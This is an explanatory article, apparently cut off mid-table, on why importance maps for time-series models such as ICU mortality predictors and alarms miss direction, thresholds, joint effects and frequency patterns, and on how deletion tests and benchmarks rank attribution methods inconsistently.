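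Jang and colleagues found that the best-scoring method depended on the test. They used a network that predicts deaths using data from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital patients. In the first test, they removed the top 10% of cells and counted how many predictions stayed the same, where fewer is better. Integrated gradients left 97.4% of predictions unchanged when it ranked cells by the size of their scores, and 85.5% when it ranked them by signed value, so that the removed cells pushed the prediction the same way. ExtremalMask left 93.0% unchanged. In the second test, they removed 50 cells one at a time and added up the changes in the predictions, where more is better. Ranking by size scored highest at 0.342, compared with 0.248 for signed ranking and 0.204 for ExtremalMask.

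### The normal value and the threshold

The score of 33.3 for hour 6 is the reading's distance from the baseline, 20 mmHg, multiplied by a weight of 5/3. A reading 10 mmHg below the baseline would score the same in an alarm that gave it twice the weight. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the reading was far from normal or the model was unusually sensitive to it.

Printing the baseline beside the map would help, but a baseline represents a missing input, not a healthy value. TimeSHAP's baseline is the average of the training data. In data from an intensive care unit, the average patient is ill, so a reading well above the baseline could be normal.

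Rezaei and Liu convert the series to what they call difference space before scoring it, which changes what counts as absence. Each entry after the first is the change from the previous reading, so zero means that nothing changed. The first patient's record becomes 80, 0, 0, −12, −4, −4. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero then gives scores of 0, 0, 0, 60, 13.3 and 6.7. These match WinIT's scores in size, but their sign also distinguishes a fall from a rise. The patient whose pressure rose gets −60, −13.3 and −6.7.

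The conversion had a large effect on ECG5000, a collection of heartbeats. Rezaei and Liu set the high-scoring entries to zero and checked whether the label from a ResNet, a common type of neural network, changed. With ordinary timesteps, the label changed in 5% of recordings or fewer for seven of the nine scoring methods. In difference space, it changed in 70% to 100% of recordings for all nine. Part of the gain may come from altering the recording more, since zeroing one difference shifts every later reading. "No change" is a sensible baseline for a heartbeat, but it doesn't tell a cardiologist how large a healthy change would be.

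A single score also leaves out thresholds. Suppose an alarm outputs 1 if the latest pressure is below 65 mmHg and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 80, readings of 64 and 40 both get an importance score of 1, though the first is 1 mmHg below the limit and the second is 25 below. In many systems, the threshold is not part of the model. For example, a network outputs a risk of 0.7, and the hospital decides what level of risk should summon a doctor. A score for the network's output can't include that decision.

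If the map of the original alarm also showed the limit of 50, a reader could work out that hour 6 contributes more than the 30-point margin and that hour 5, at 26.7, contributes less. This works because the alarm is a weighted sum. For a neural network, the reader would have to run altered records through the model, as counterfactual methods do.

### The shape formed by several timesteps

Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak, buying just after a trough, and waiting otherwise. It needs three consecutive prices to recognise a peak or a trough. It recommends selling after prices of 10, 12 and 11, and buying after 12, 10 and 11. All three prices matter in both cases, so an ideal mask is 1, 1, 1 for both, and a reader can't tell from it which is the peak and which is the trough.

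Crabbé and van der Schaar use the example to argue that a method should take neighbouring timesteps into account when calculating importance, as Dynamask's blur does. But Dynamask still outputs one number per cell, so the reader has to look at the prices and guess which property of them the model responded to. This is easy with three prices but harder in a long recording with many variables, where the highlighted cells may form several shapes at once.

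Crabbé and van der Schaar acknowledge that a map of a long sequence can be overwhelming, and that marking 90% of the inputs doesn't make a prediction easier to interpret. *Implet* (2025) similarly criticizes the number of scores, and builds explanations from subsequences, which are short stretches of the series.

### Joint effects

Suppose three alarms each watch for low pressure and a fast pulse, and a patient has both. The first alarm sounds only if both signs are present. The second sounds if either is present. The third shows a risk to which each sign adds one half. Taking the absence of both signs as the baseline, the Shapley values are the same for all three:

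| Alarm | Output with pressure sign only | Output with pulse sign only | Output with both | Shapley values (pressure, pulse) | Output after correcting pressure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both signs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs either sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Adds half for each sign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Correcting the pressure silences the first alarm, has no effect on the second and halves the third. Scoring inputs by removing them one at a time would distinguish the alarms, giving pressure scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. But both inputs would score zero for the second alarm, which either sign can trigger alone, so the scores would wrongly suggest that neither input contributed.

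An extra score for each pair of inputs would also tell the three alarms apart. This score is the output with both signs, minus the outputs with each sign alone, plus the output with neither. It is 1, −1 and 0 for the three alarms. However, a recording with 1,440 cells has more than a million pairs to score.

### Patterns that sit in no single timestep

Some models respond to a property of the whole recording, such as how fast it oscillates. Take a recording of eight readings that alternates between 1 and −1, and a detector that computes

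(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅ − x₆ + x₇ − x₈) / 8

The output is 1. Replacing any one reading with 0 lowers it by 1/8, so the map gives all eight readings the same score. The map is accurate, but a reader would learn nothing about the alternation from it. A map over frequencies would put all the importance on the highest frequency.

This failure was newly described in 2023. In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) called such properties latent features and knew of no method that could highlight them when explaining a trained classifier. They built artificial recordings by adding sine waves, so they knew what distinguished the two classes.

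The longer journal version, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), describes ten experiments. The label depended on a short shape somewhere in the recording in four experiments, and on the frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or amplitude of the main wave in the other six. The researchers trained six classifiers and explained them with methods that included integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, a general Shapley method.

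The maps were not interpretable when the label depended on a latent feature. Poor training can't explain this in the frequency experiments, where the classifiers were 91% to 97% accurate, compared with 62% to 93% for the shapes. It may have contributed in the phase experiments, where one recurrent network was only 52% accurate. Schröder and colleagues also tested the methods on real data from a predictive maintenance problem with known latent patterns.

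They suggest using the map's appearance as a clue. If it highlights a single stretch, the model is probably responding to a shape there. If the map is unreadable, they recommend counterfactual methods. An analyst who already suspects that a particular latent feature matters can compute it, train the model on it and score that feature directly.

A year later, Rezaei and Liu did something similar without retraining. Before the model, they added a step that turns a list of frequencies back into the original series. The predictions stay the same, but the input is now the list of frequencies, so any existing method can score frequencies instead of timesteps. The same approach works with any reversible conversion, including the hour-to-hour differences above.

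They tried this on FordA, a collection of engine noise recordings. Setting the high-scoring timesteps to zero changed the ResNet's label in 51% or 52% of recordings for seven of the nine methods. FordA has two classes, so this is about what one would expect if the network gave every altered recording the same label. Setting the high-scoring frequencies to zero instead changed the label in 98% of recordings for integrated gradients and 97% for DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, but only 61% and 63% for two Shapley methods. On a second network, switching from timesteps to frequencies raised integrated gradients from 42% to 90%, while DeepLIFT scored 0% with both.

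A frequency map can also miss part of what a model uses. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, point out that a model may use a brief shape and a rhythm at once. A frequency map then highlights the rhythm, while a time map highlights the shape because the rhythm's importance is spread thinly over the whole recording.

To detect such cases they use an uncertainty principle, a mathematical limit on how compact a signal can be. If a signal has N timesteps, then

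(number of nonzero timesteps) × (number of nonzero frequencies) ≥ N

The alternating recording has eight nonzero timesteps and one nonzero frequency, so the product is 8, which just meets the limit. Suppose the maps for a 500-step recording highlight 5 timesteps and 10 frequencies. The product is 50, below the limit of 500, so the two maps can't be showing the same feature. Real maps rarely contain exact zeros, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version of the rule that ignores very small scores. Two maps that meet the limit may still show different features.

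How often the maps break the limit depends heavily on the data, and also on the scoring method. For ResNets explained with integrated gradients, the maps broke it in 95% of samples for a forecast of Australian electricity demand and in none for a set of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Plain gradients never broke the limit, while LIME, which is designed to select only a few inputs, nearly always did.

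In one of their examples, a model had to distinguish adults from newborns using recordings whose average level differed between the two groups. In one case, the map over time highlighted an unusual shape, while the frequency map highlighted the average level, which the model was relying on. A developer who saw only the map over time could have missed this shortcut.

Explanations of forecasts have the same problem. *FreqLens* (2026) notes that methods which assign a prediction to individual timesteps cannot directly identify periodic patterns. Scoring frequencies solves this, but an engineer who learns that one frequency matters most still doesn't know whether the vibration at that frequency is too strong or too weak, or how much of it the machine can tolerate.

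### Sufficient and necessary inputs

Dynamask and ExtremalMask search for cells that are sufficient for the prediction, meaning that the model gives the same output when only those cells keep their real values. Someone who wants a different output needs to know which cells are necessary, the ones that change the prediction when altered. Low pressure is sufficient but not necessary in the alarm that needs either sign, and the reverse is true in the alarm that needs both.

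The three readings that Dynamask keeps for the blood pressure alarm are not necessary, since blurring exactly those three leaves the alarm sounding.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, define both properties as probabilities. For a set of cells M, let "keep" be the event that the model gives its original label when only the cells in M have their real values. Let "drop" be the event that the label changes when the cells in M lose their real values and the rest keep theirs. Then

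probability of sufficiency = P(keep | drop)
probability of necessity = P(drop | keep)
probability of both = P(keep and drop)

The method calculates the probabilities by substituting random values, drawn using each cell's mean and variance in the training data. Necessity in this sense therefore depends on how the method fills in missing values, as an importance score does.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that detects heart attacks from an ECG. During a heart attack, one part of the signal is raised in recordings from electrodes near the damage, and often lowered in recordings from the opposite side. They suppose that either sign alone is enough to preserve the diagnosis, but that hiding the raised part reverses it while hiding the lowered part does not. This combination is unusual because the lowered part is still visible when only the raised part is hidden, so the diagnosis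 can reverse only if something else in the recording counts against a heart attack.

The TimePNS method first learns a mask that preserves the prediction. It also trains a model of hidden factors that could have produced the recording and of how those factors influence one another over time. It then alters one hidden factor at a time, lets the change spread to later timesteps, rebuilds the recording and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. The mask shifts towards factors that greatly reduce confidence when altered.

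Ma and colleagues compared TimePNS with two other mask methods, TimeX and TimeX++, on one recording from an epilepsy dataset. Each method kept half of the recording, and each half preserved the prediction. Removing the kept half lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The half that TimeX kept was therefore sufficient for the prediction but hardly necessary.

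The broader results are consistent with this single case. On three real datasets, removing the cells that TimePNS ranked highest damaged predictions more than removing the top-ranked cells of any competing method. On three artificial datasets with known important cells, TimePNS scored 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. TimeX scored 0.69, 0.87 and 0.83, and Dynamask 0.31, 0.14 and 0.22. On two of these three datasets, however, TimePNS did worse than TimeX on a separate measure of how many of the important cells each method found. Its repeated alterations also take a lot of computation.

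A test of necessity is closer to something a reader can act on, but a doctor or engineer can't replace half a recording with random values. The test shows that the prediction depends on the replaced cells, but not which smaller change would be enough to change it.

### Direct and mediated influence

Consecutive readings usually resemble each other, which creates another ambiguity. If the first of two readings helps determine the second, and the model uses only the second, then the first affects the forecast only through the second. It is unclear whether this mediated influence should count toward the first reading's score. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, from July 2026, says that an explanation should give the first reading a score of zero.

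The paper concerns forecasting and global scores, which summarise a model's behaviour over many recordings. It defines a model's dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the input still carries information about the forecast when all the other inputs are known. An analyst can turn scores into a graph as well, by drawing an arrow for every input whose score exceeds a chosen cut-off. The explanation is DAG-faithful if its graph implies the same independences as the model's. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows that never lead back to their starting point.)

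To meet this standard, it is not enough that models which agree on all real data receive the same explanation. An input must also score zero if it adds no information to the others. The paper tests both conditions on models with two readings, x₁ and x₂:

- f₁ = βx₂ uses only the second reading.
- f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁ uses both.
- f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) has an extra term that is zero whenever the second reading is exactly δ times the first.

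The models f₁ and f₃ come from the earlier TimeSHAP example, where the data have no noise and both models give the same forecasts. To compare f₁ with f₂, the paper adds random noise to the second reading. By the paper's standard, the score for the first reading should be zero under f₁ and f₃ and above zero under f₂.

| Method | Score under f₁ (should be 0) | Score under f₂ (should be above 0) | Score under f₃ (should be 0) |
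|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| WinIT, FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Shapley and gradient methods all find a link under f₃ that has no effect on real data. FIT, WinIT and Dynamask avoid this error, according to the paper, because their replacement values are more realistic. But they give the first reading little or no importance even when the model uses it. The paper still describes them as the most promising starting point.

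The evidence for that is weak. WinIT and FIT give zero in every case, but a method that ignored its input would do the same. Dynamask's only success is a score of 0.01, but the paper counts the same score as an error when TS-MULE gives it under f₁.

The table also conflicts with one of the paper's theorems. According to the proof, Shapley methods give the first reading a nonzero score under f₁ because it helps to predict the second, but KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP gave it 0.00. The argument holds if a method fills in a missing second reading with values that are likely given the first. If the method fills in each reading independently, the first reading scores zero because f₁ never uses it.

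The noise-free scenario raises a further difficulty because each reading determines the other exactly, so neither adds information once the other is known. By the paper's definition, neither reading has an arrow to the forecast, although f₁ is computed entirely from the second. The definition works for readings that are merely similar but fails for exact duplicates, just as removing one input at a time failed for the alarm that needs either sign.

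Whether to remove mediated influence depends on the reader's purpose. A developer checking what the network uses needs the direct links. A doctor deciding when to treat may also care about the indirect ones, because raising the pressure at hour 1 could raise it at hour 2 and change the forecast, even if the network never uses the value from hour 1.

### Would a correct calculation fill the gaps?

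The paper's abstract attributes the main failure of existing methods to how they compute scores, "not the scalar format itself", but the paper later calls the same failure representational, because a single number cannot record which other variables an influence depends on. To fix this, it proposes a larger array with one entry for each combination of source variable, forecast variable and timestep.

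The abstract is right about the models above. A single correct score would separate f₂ from f₁ and f₃ if it were above zero under f₂ and zero under the other two. But such a score can leave out direction, thresholds and shapes, as the blood pressure alarm shows. All six readings affect the alarm's index directly, so if no reading exactly determines another, the correct graph has an arrow from every hour. An alarm that sounds when pressure rises has the same graph, as does one with a limit of 75 instead of 50. A reader with a perfectly DAG-faithful explanation would know that all six hours count, but not that the alarm responds to a fall or how large the fall must be.

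Signed entries in the larger array could give direction, but not a threshold or a normal value. The array is also much harder to read than a saliency map. For 30 variables over 48 hours, it has 43,200 entries for each forecast hour, compared with 1,440 cells in the recording. The paper acknowledges that people can't read such an array directly and leaves its presentation for later work.

### The case for scores

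Scores take little compute, and most methods work on a trained model as it is, without new labels or expert definitions. WinIT must first train a generator, but after that its running time grows only in proportion to the length of its window. Leung and colleagues applied it to several recurrent networks and a convolutional network, with similar results.

Scores can also narrow the search. In one of Leung and colleagues' tests, each recording had three variables and 80 timesteps, and the label changed two timesteps after a spike in one variable. Only one of the 240 values was the true cause. Its average rank was 1.0 with WinIT, 1.1 with Dynamask, 3.1 with integrated gradients and 168 with FIT, which assigns importance only at the moment the prediction changes. An engineer who checked WinIT's top-ranked value would almost always have found the spike.

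On the MIMIC-III hospital data, Leung and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring of each patient's 1,344 cells and measured the model's AUC, the probability that it rates a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor. The AUC fell from 0.81 by 0.099 with WinIT's scores, by 0.082 with Dynamask's and by 0.020 with scores from integrated gradients. The test overwrote every later reading of each removed variable, so it altered many more than 50 cells and favoured methods that give early cells high scores. WinIT still produced the largest drop when the researchers limited the overwriting.

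The search is less reliable when the pattern is more complicated. In a harder simulation, the true cells had an average rank of 85 with WinIT and 285 with integrated gradients. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) found that methods sometimes identified the right timesteps but not the variables that mattered then, even when the classifier was more than 95% accurate.

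A short list of places to look is most useful to someone who can recognise what is there, such as a cardiologist who can identify a highlighted wave as abnormal. For other readers, Leung and colleagues suggest that future methods identify patterns or trends across several readings instead of scoring each reading separately.

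## Comparing two explanations that disagree

Two methods will often give an analyst different shortlists of important readings. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

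An analyst can learn about the model from a disagreement only if everything else in the comparison stayed the same. People compare explanations from two methods on one recording, or explanations for two patients, two moments in one patient's stay, or two models, and what has to stay the same depends on the comparison.

### Two methods, one recording

Suppose a network predicts a 95% probability that a patient will die, and three methods each give the patient's 4 a.m. blood pressure reading an importance score of 0.9.

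- With TimeSHAP, the reading adds 90 percentage points to the probability compared with its background value, averaged over all orders of adding the inputs.
- With Dynamask, the altered record contains a blend of 90% of the real reading and 10% of the local average.
- With WinIT, the prediction changes by 0.9 more when a generator replaces the readings from 4 a.m. onwards than when it replaces those from 5 a.m. onwards, on average over the predictions in the window. Leung and colleagues add up the changes in the probabilities of all classes, so a shift of 45 percentage points from survival to death counts as 0.9.

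The Shapley value and the WinIT score both measure changes in probability, but they count the same shift differently and are computed by removing different readings. The mask value is a setting of the altered record and doesn't measure an effect. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable.

Dividing each map by its highest score puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores still measure different things. For hours 4, 5 and 6 of the blood pressure alarm, the rescaled scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1 from TimeSHAP with a baseline of 80, and 1, 0.22 and 0.11 from WinIT. Rescaling also gives every map a top score of 1, even if the patient's readings barely affected the output.

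The data scientists instead looked at which inputs ranked highest, their order, their signs, and whether one particular input outranked another. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these criteria. The table shows the measures for the same two maps of the alarm.

| Measure | What it counts | TimeSHAP (baseline 80) against WinIT |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 3 | Share of the top inputs that appear in both lists | 1 |
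| Rank agreement, top 3 | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | Not valid, because WinIT's signs don't show direction |
| Signed rank agreement, top 3 | Share with the same position and the same sign | Not valid, for the same reason |
| Rank correlation, all six hours | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.74 |
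| Rank correlation, hours 4 to 6 | The same, for chosen inputs only | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, hours 4 to 6 | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0 |

The two maps identify the same hours as important but rank them in opposite order. The correlation of 0.74 comes from the first three hours, which score zero in both. In a long recording most cells hardly matter, so a correlation over all cells can hide a reversal among the few that do. It can also exaggerate a disagreement if the tiny scores are ordered differently.

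Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between explanation methods on criminal-risk and credit records, news articles and photographs, but not on time series. For the 11 top-ranked words of a news article, rank agreement between most pairs of methods was below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored unit affects agreement. This evidence is indirect, because the patch and pixel comparisons also used different methods, but it is a reason to check whether two time series methods that disagree about cells agree about variables or longer stretches of time.

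They also asked 25 researchers and engineers how they deal with disagreements. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method; five had no way to decide; and two used a measure of faithfulness.

Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because methods satisfy different formal requirements and the analyst has to choose between those requirements. The alarm supports this view because the TimeSHAP and WinIT maps are both accurate but describe different things. If two methods share a definition and a baseline and still disagree, however, at least one is a poor approximation, and more samples or computation may resolve the disagreement.

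Some researchers combine the methods instead. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) merges rankings from five methods into a consensus about which electrodes matter to models that detect depression from brain recordings. Two electrodes at the right side and back of the head ranked highest overall, although results varied between methods. A consensus can filter out the quirks of one method, but it depends on which methods are included. For example, three methods with a zero baseline would outweigh one with a sensible baseline.

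*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. That could make the model easier to explain, but agreement that comes from training is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

### Two patients, one method

Scores from a single method share a definition, but the analyst still has to choose a baseline, which units to score and which output to explain. Explaining the alarm with a baseline of 80 mmHg gave hour 6 a score of +33.3 for one patient and −33.3 for another, though both had the same 16 mmHg fall.

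Two explanations can be of different outputs without anyone noticing. Jang and colleagues explain the probability of the class the network predicts. If the network predicts death for one patient and survival for another, a positive score for lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, means that lactate raised the predicted probability of death for the first patient and of survival for the second. To compare the scores, the analyst has to explain the probability of the same class, such as death, for both patients.

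The scale of the output matters too. Many classifiers compute a log-odds value, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then convert it into a probability p. An input with a log-odds score of 2.2 can raise one patient's risk by 40 percentage points, from 50% to 90%, and another's by about 9, from 90% to 98.8%.

TimeSHAP adds another difference when it merges old timesteps to reduce computation. It sets the merging point separately for each recording, so a block labelled "earlier hours" might cover 10 hours for one patient and 40 for another.

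The amount of highlighting also doesn't help in comparing two Dynamask maps, because the user chooses it in advance. If the user asks for half of the cells, Dynamask highlights three of the alarm's six hours for the patient whose pressure fell. It also targets three hours for a patient whose pressure stayed at 80 throughout, even though blurring a flat record changes nothing and any three hours would do equally well.

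The extremal version of Dynamask searches for the smallest share that keeps the error below a limit. This removes this obstacle, since it would highlight no hours for the flat record. But the number of hours highlighted then depends on the limit. For the patient whose pressure fell, with the three-point blur, it highlights three hours if the index must stay at exactly 80, two if the index may move by 4 points, one if it may move by 8, and none if it may move by 15. Comparing the two patients therefore requires the same limit and the same type of blur for both.

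Leung and colleagues' results on predicting deaths in the MIMIC-III hospital data may show that importance scores work less well when ranked across patients than within each patient. They removed either the 50 highest-scoring cells of each patient or the highest-scoring 5% of cells across all patients. The second method removes more cells, about 67 per patient on average, so the model's AUC should drop at least as much. For WinIT, the drop was almost the same, 0.099 and 0.098. For Dynamask, it shrank from 0.082 to 0.068, which would fit if its scores rank cells better within a patient than between patients. The drop also shrank for two methods that replace one cell at a time and have no preset area, so Dynamask's preset area can't be the whole explanation.

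### Two adjacent moments

A model that updates its risk estimate every five minutes has a new output to explain each time. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) examines how this affects explanations of a network that predicts circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. The study applied 14 explanation methods to intensive care patients. For each patient, a seven-day stay has 231 variables and 2,016 five-minute steps, or 465,696 cells.

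Nine of the methods, including integrated gradients and several Shapley, gradient and removal methods, give a separate map for every prediction. A full set of maps for one patient and one class would contain about 939 million scores. Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for two consecutive steps, five minutes apart, from each of two patients already in circulatory failure. The maps differed sharply, although the patient's condition should hardly have changed in that time.

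A sharp change like this may be a failure of the methods, as they treat it, but it can also be faithful to the model. Suppose the blood pressure alarm moves its six-hour window forward by an hour and the new reading is 60. It now compares hours 2 to 4 with hours 5 to 7, and the index is 73.3 instead of 80. With a baseline of 80, hour 4 scored +20 before the update and scores −20 after it. Both maps are correct, because hour 4's low reading has moved from the later half of the window, where it made the fall larger, to the earlier half, where it makes the fall look smaller.

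Part of the change also comes from how the analyst aligns the maps. If they are aligned by clock time, the score for hour 4 changes sign. If they are aligned by the age of each reading, the scores for the three latest readings stay positive, going from 33.3, 26.7 and 20 (newest first) before the update to 33.3, 33.3 and 26.7 after it. Yadav and Subbian found that the gradient and Shapley methods put most of the importance on the current timestep and almost none on past ones. The clock time highlighted by such a map changes with every prediction, even if the model always relies on the newest reading.

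The near-empty past is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what preceded the failure, and there is no agreed way to merge the maps into one that would show it. Yadav and Subbian mention averaging and rolling windows but don't find grounds for choosing either. The choice can affect the result. Removing 50 cells per patient lowered AUC by 0.076 when Leung and colleagues summarised each reading's WinIT scores by their mean, and by 0.063 when they used the maximum.

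Other methods in the study failed in different ways. Removing one cell at a time produced maps that looked like random noise. FIT's scores jumped from step to step, perhaps because it reacts to brief shifts in the prediction. Some removal methods gave nonzero scores to readings taken after the prediction, even though the network could not have used them.

Yadav and Subbian prefer Dynamask and ExtremalMask, whose scores changed more smoothly and rose before or near the start of circulatory failure. The evidence is thin because it comes from looking at maps for two patients, with no measure of faithfulness. The mask methods also had an easier task, since each produced one map for the whole stay and there were no neighbouring maps to compare it with. Dynamask can penalise jumps between timesteps, and if it did so here, its smooth maps partly reflect the penalty. Yadav and Subbian recommend masks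 for developing and debugging models, but not for bedside decisions.

Some papers nevertheless use smoothness itself as a test of explanations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score that falls as explanations differ more between adjacent timesteps, with an exception for real events such as a sudden change in the process. *NVExplain* (2026) describes TimeSHAP's map of a weather forecast as fragmented and noisy, with a roughness of 0.474 compared with 0.010 for the paper's own method. But a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly smooth, and the alarm's maps would score worse because they correctly show that the role of hour 4 had changed.

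A more useful check is whether the change is larger than the method's random variation. TimeSHAP's scores on the bank data, for example, varied widely between repeated runs. *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* measures the uncertainty of importance scores in critical care by switching off random parts of a network during repeated runs.

### Two models

To compare what two models rely on, the analyst gives both the same recordings, explains the same output on the same scale, and uses the same method. Even then, the maps can differ for reasons unrelated to what the models compute. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that return the same output for every input. DeepLIFT passes differences back through the layers one by one, so its scores depend on how the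 network is wired. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem.

In 2020, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* found that how well maps recovered the informative cells of artificial recordings depended more on the model's architecture than on the choice of method. For the LSTM, a common recurrent network, removing the highest-scoring cells did no more damage than removing random ones. If a convolutional network's map is clear and an LSTM's is scattered, the LSTM may rely on scattered readings, or the method may fail on it.

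Random variation in training can change a model's explanations. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of one clinical network, differing only in their random starting values, to test whether its attention scores, the weights it gives to parts of its input, were consistent. A comparison of two different models needs a smaller control of the same kind. If five retrained copies of one model differ from each other as much as they differ from the other model, the importance maps give no evidence of anything specific to either model.

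Developers face a similar comparison whenever they update a model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested whether explanations from an older model still fitted a newer model's decisions as the data changed, and found that they largely did, but not completely.

### Deletion tests

An analyst who has ruled out these causes and still has two conflicting maps can try to test them. Most published comparisons use a faithfulness test called a deletion test, which replaces the highest-scoring cells in each map. The map whose deletions change the model's output more is judged more faithful. The tester has to choose how to rank the cells, what to replace them with and how to measure the change, and any of these choices can determine which map does better.

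*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) contrasts two established versions of the test, which rank cells differently. InterpretTime ranks only cells with positive scores and replaces them with random values from a chosen distribution. AUC Difference ranks cells by the absolute value of their scores and replaces them with values from a recording of the opposite class. A cell with a large negative score is therefore among the first that AUC Difference replaces, but InterpretTime never replaces it.

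Replacing a single reading also removes little information if its neighbours are almost the same. Leung and colleagues therefore tried three ways of extending the replacement:

- END overwrites the important reading and all later readings of that variable with the last value before it.
- STD does the same but stops once the real value has moved more than one standard deviation from the first overwritten reading.
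- STD-BAL follows STD but works down the ranking until it has overwritten a fixed total number of readings.

Under END, marking hour 5 of a 48-hour record removes 44 readings, while marking hour 47 removes two. This penalises gradient methods, which tend to mark recent readings. STD reduces the advantage of early marks. STD-BAL deletes the same number of readings for every method, but it deletes less of any pattern spread over many hours.

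WinIT ranked first throughout the MIMIC-III test, but the order of the gradient methods relative to FIT and the single-cell removal methods changed between END and the other two. An analyst choosing between integrated gradients and FIT could therefore end up preferring either one with the same data and network.

When a test deletes many cells at once, positive and negative effects cancel out, as with the three cells contributing +30, −30 and +5. Jang and colleagues raised this problem. Such tests favour methods whose top cells all have effects in the same direction, even if other cells are more important.

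Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), deletes the cells one at a time and adds up the size of every change:

CPD = Σ |output after k deletions − output after k + 1 deletions|

Deleting the +30 and −30 cells now scores 30 + 30 = 60, while deleting the +30 and +5 cells scores 35. Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method could inflate its total by alternating positive and negative cells. The measure also counts every change in the output, including any caused by replacement values that look unlike real data.

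The result of a deletion test can also depend on the class. If the alarm's test replaces readings with 80, deletions can silence an alarm but can never trigger one for a patient whose readings are already all 80, however good the explanation is. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found large differences between classes across four datasets and five methods. The replacement strategies that worked best overall often had the largest differences, and the best strategy varied with the dataset and the network.

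### Tests with a known answer

Artificial recordings let researchers test a map without deleting anything. A researcher inserts a pattern that determines the label, trains a network and checks whether the map highlights the cells of the pattern. The usual measures are precision, the share of highlighted cells that belong to the pattern, and recall, the share of the pattern's cells that the map highlights. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the two across all cut-offs for counting a cell as highlighted.

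The weakness is that the network's designer knows which cells determine the label but not which ones the network uses. If a pattern covers ten timesteps and the network uses only three, a faithful importance map will leave out the other seven.

Scoring rules can also change the result. On State, an artificial dataset, Dynamask ranked above WinIT, with an AUPRC of 0.278 compared with 0.26. Dynamask's masks contain many identical values near 0 and 1, and its score of 0.278 relied on drawing straight lines across the gaps that these ties leave in the precision-recall curve. When Leung and colleagues computed the area without those lines, Dynamask's score fell to 0.038 and WinIT's stayed at 0.26.

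The known-answer test and the deletion test can disagree, even though deleting the cells that determine the label should change the prediction. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al., 2025) applied both tests to artificial series and found that they often gave opposite results. In the 2020 benchmark, too, the methods that caused the steepest drop in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall.

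Jang and colleagues' results show the same split on a dataset called Switch-Feature. ExtremalMask recovered the inserted pattern better than their own method, TIMING, with a precision of 0.978 against 0.926. But TIMING's top cells changed the network's output more, with a CPD of 0.208 against 0.174.

### Rankings in published benchmarks

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven methods on artificial data. One dataset, FreqShapes, has 6,100 recordings of one variable over 50 timesteps, in four classes. On this dataset, integrated gradients, published in 2017, scored an AUPRC of 0.752. WinIT scored 0.507 and Dynamask 0.220, although both were designed specifically for time series. The table compares these scores with earlier results for the same three methods. Higher is better in every column.

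| Method | Deaths in MIMIC-III: drop in AUC, 50 cells per patient, END (Leung and colleagues) | Deaths in MIMIC-III: CPD, 50 cells set to zero (Jang and colleagues) | Delayed spike: AUPRC (Leung and colleagues) | FreqShapes: AUPRC (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
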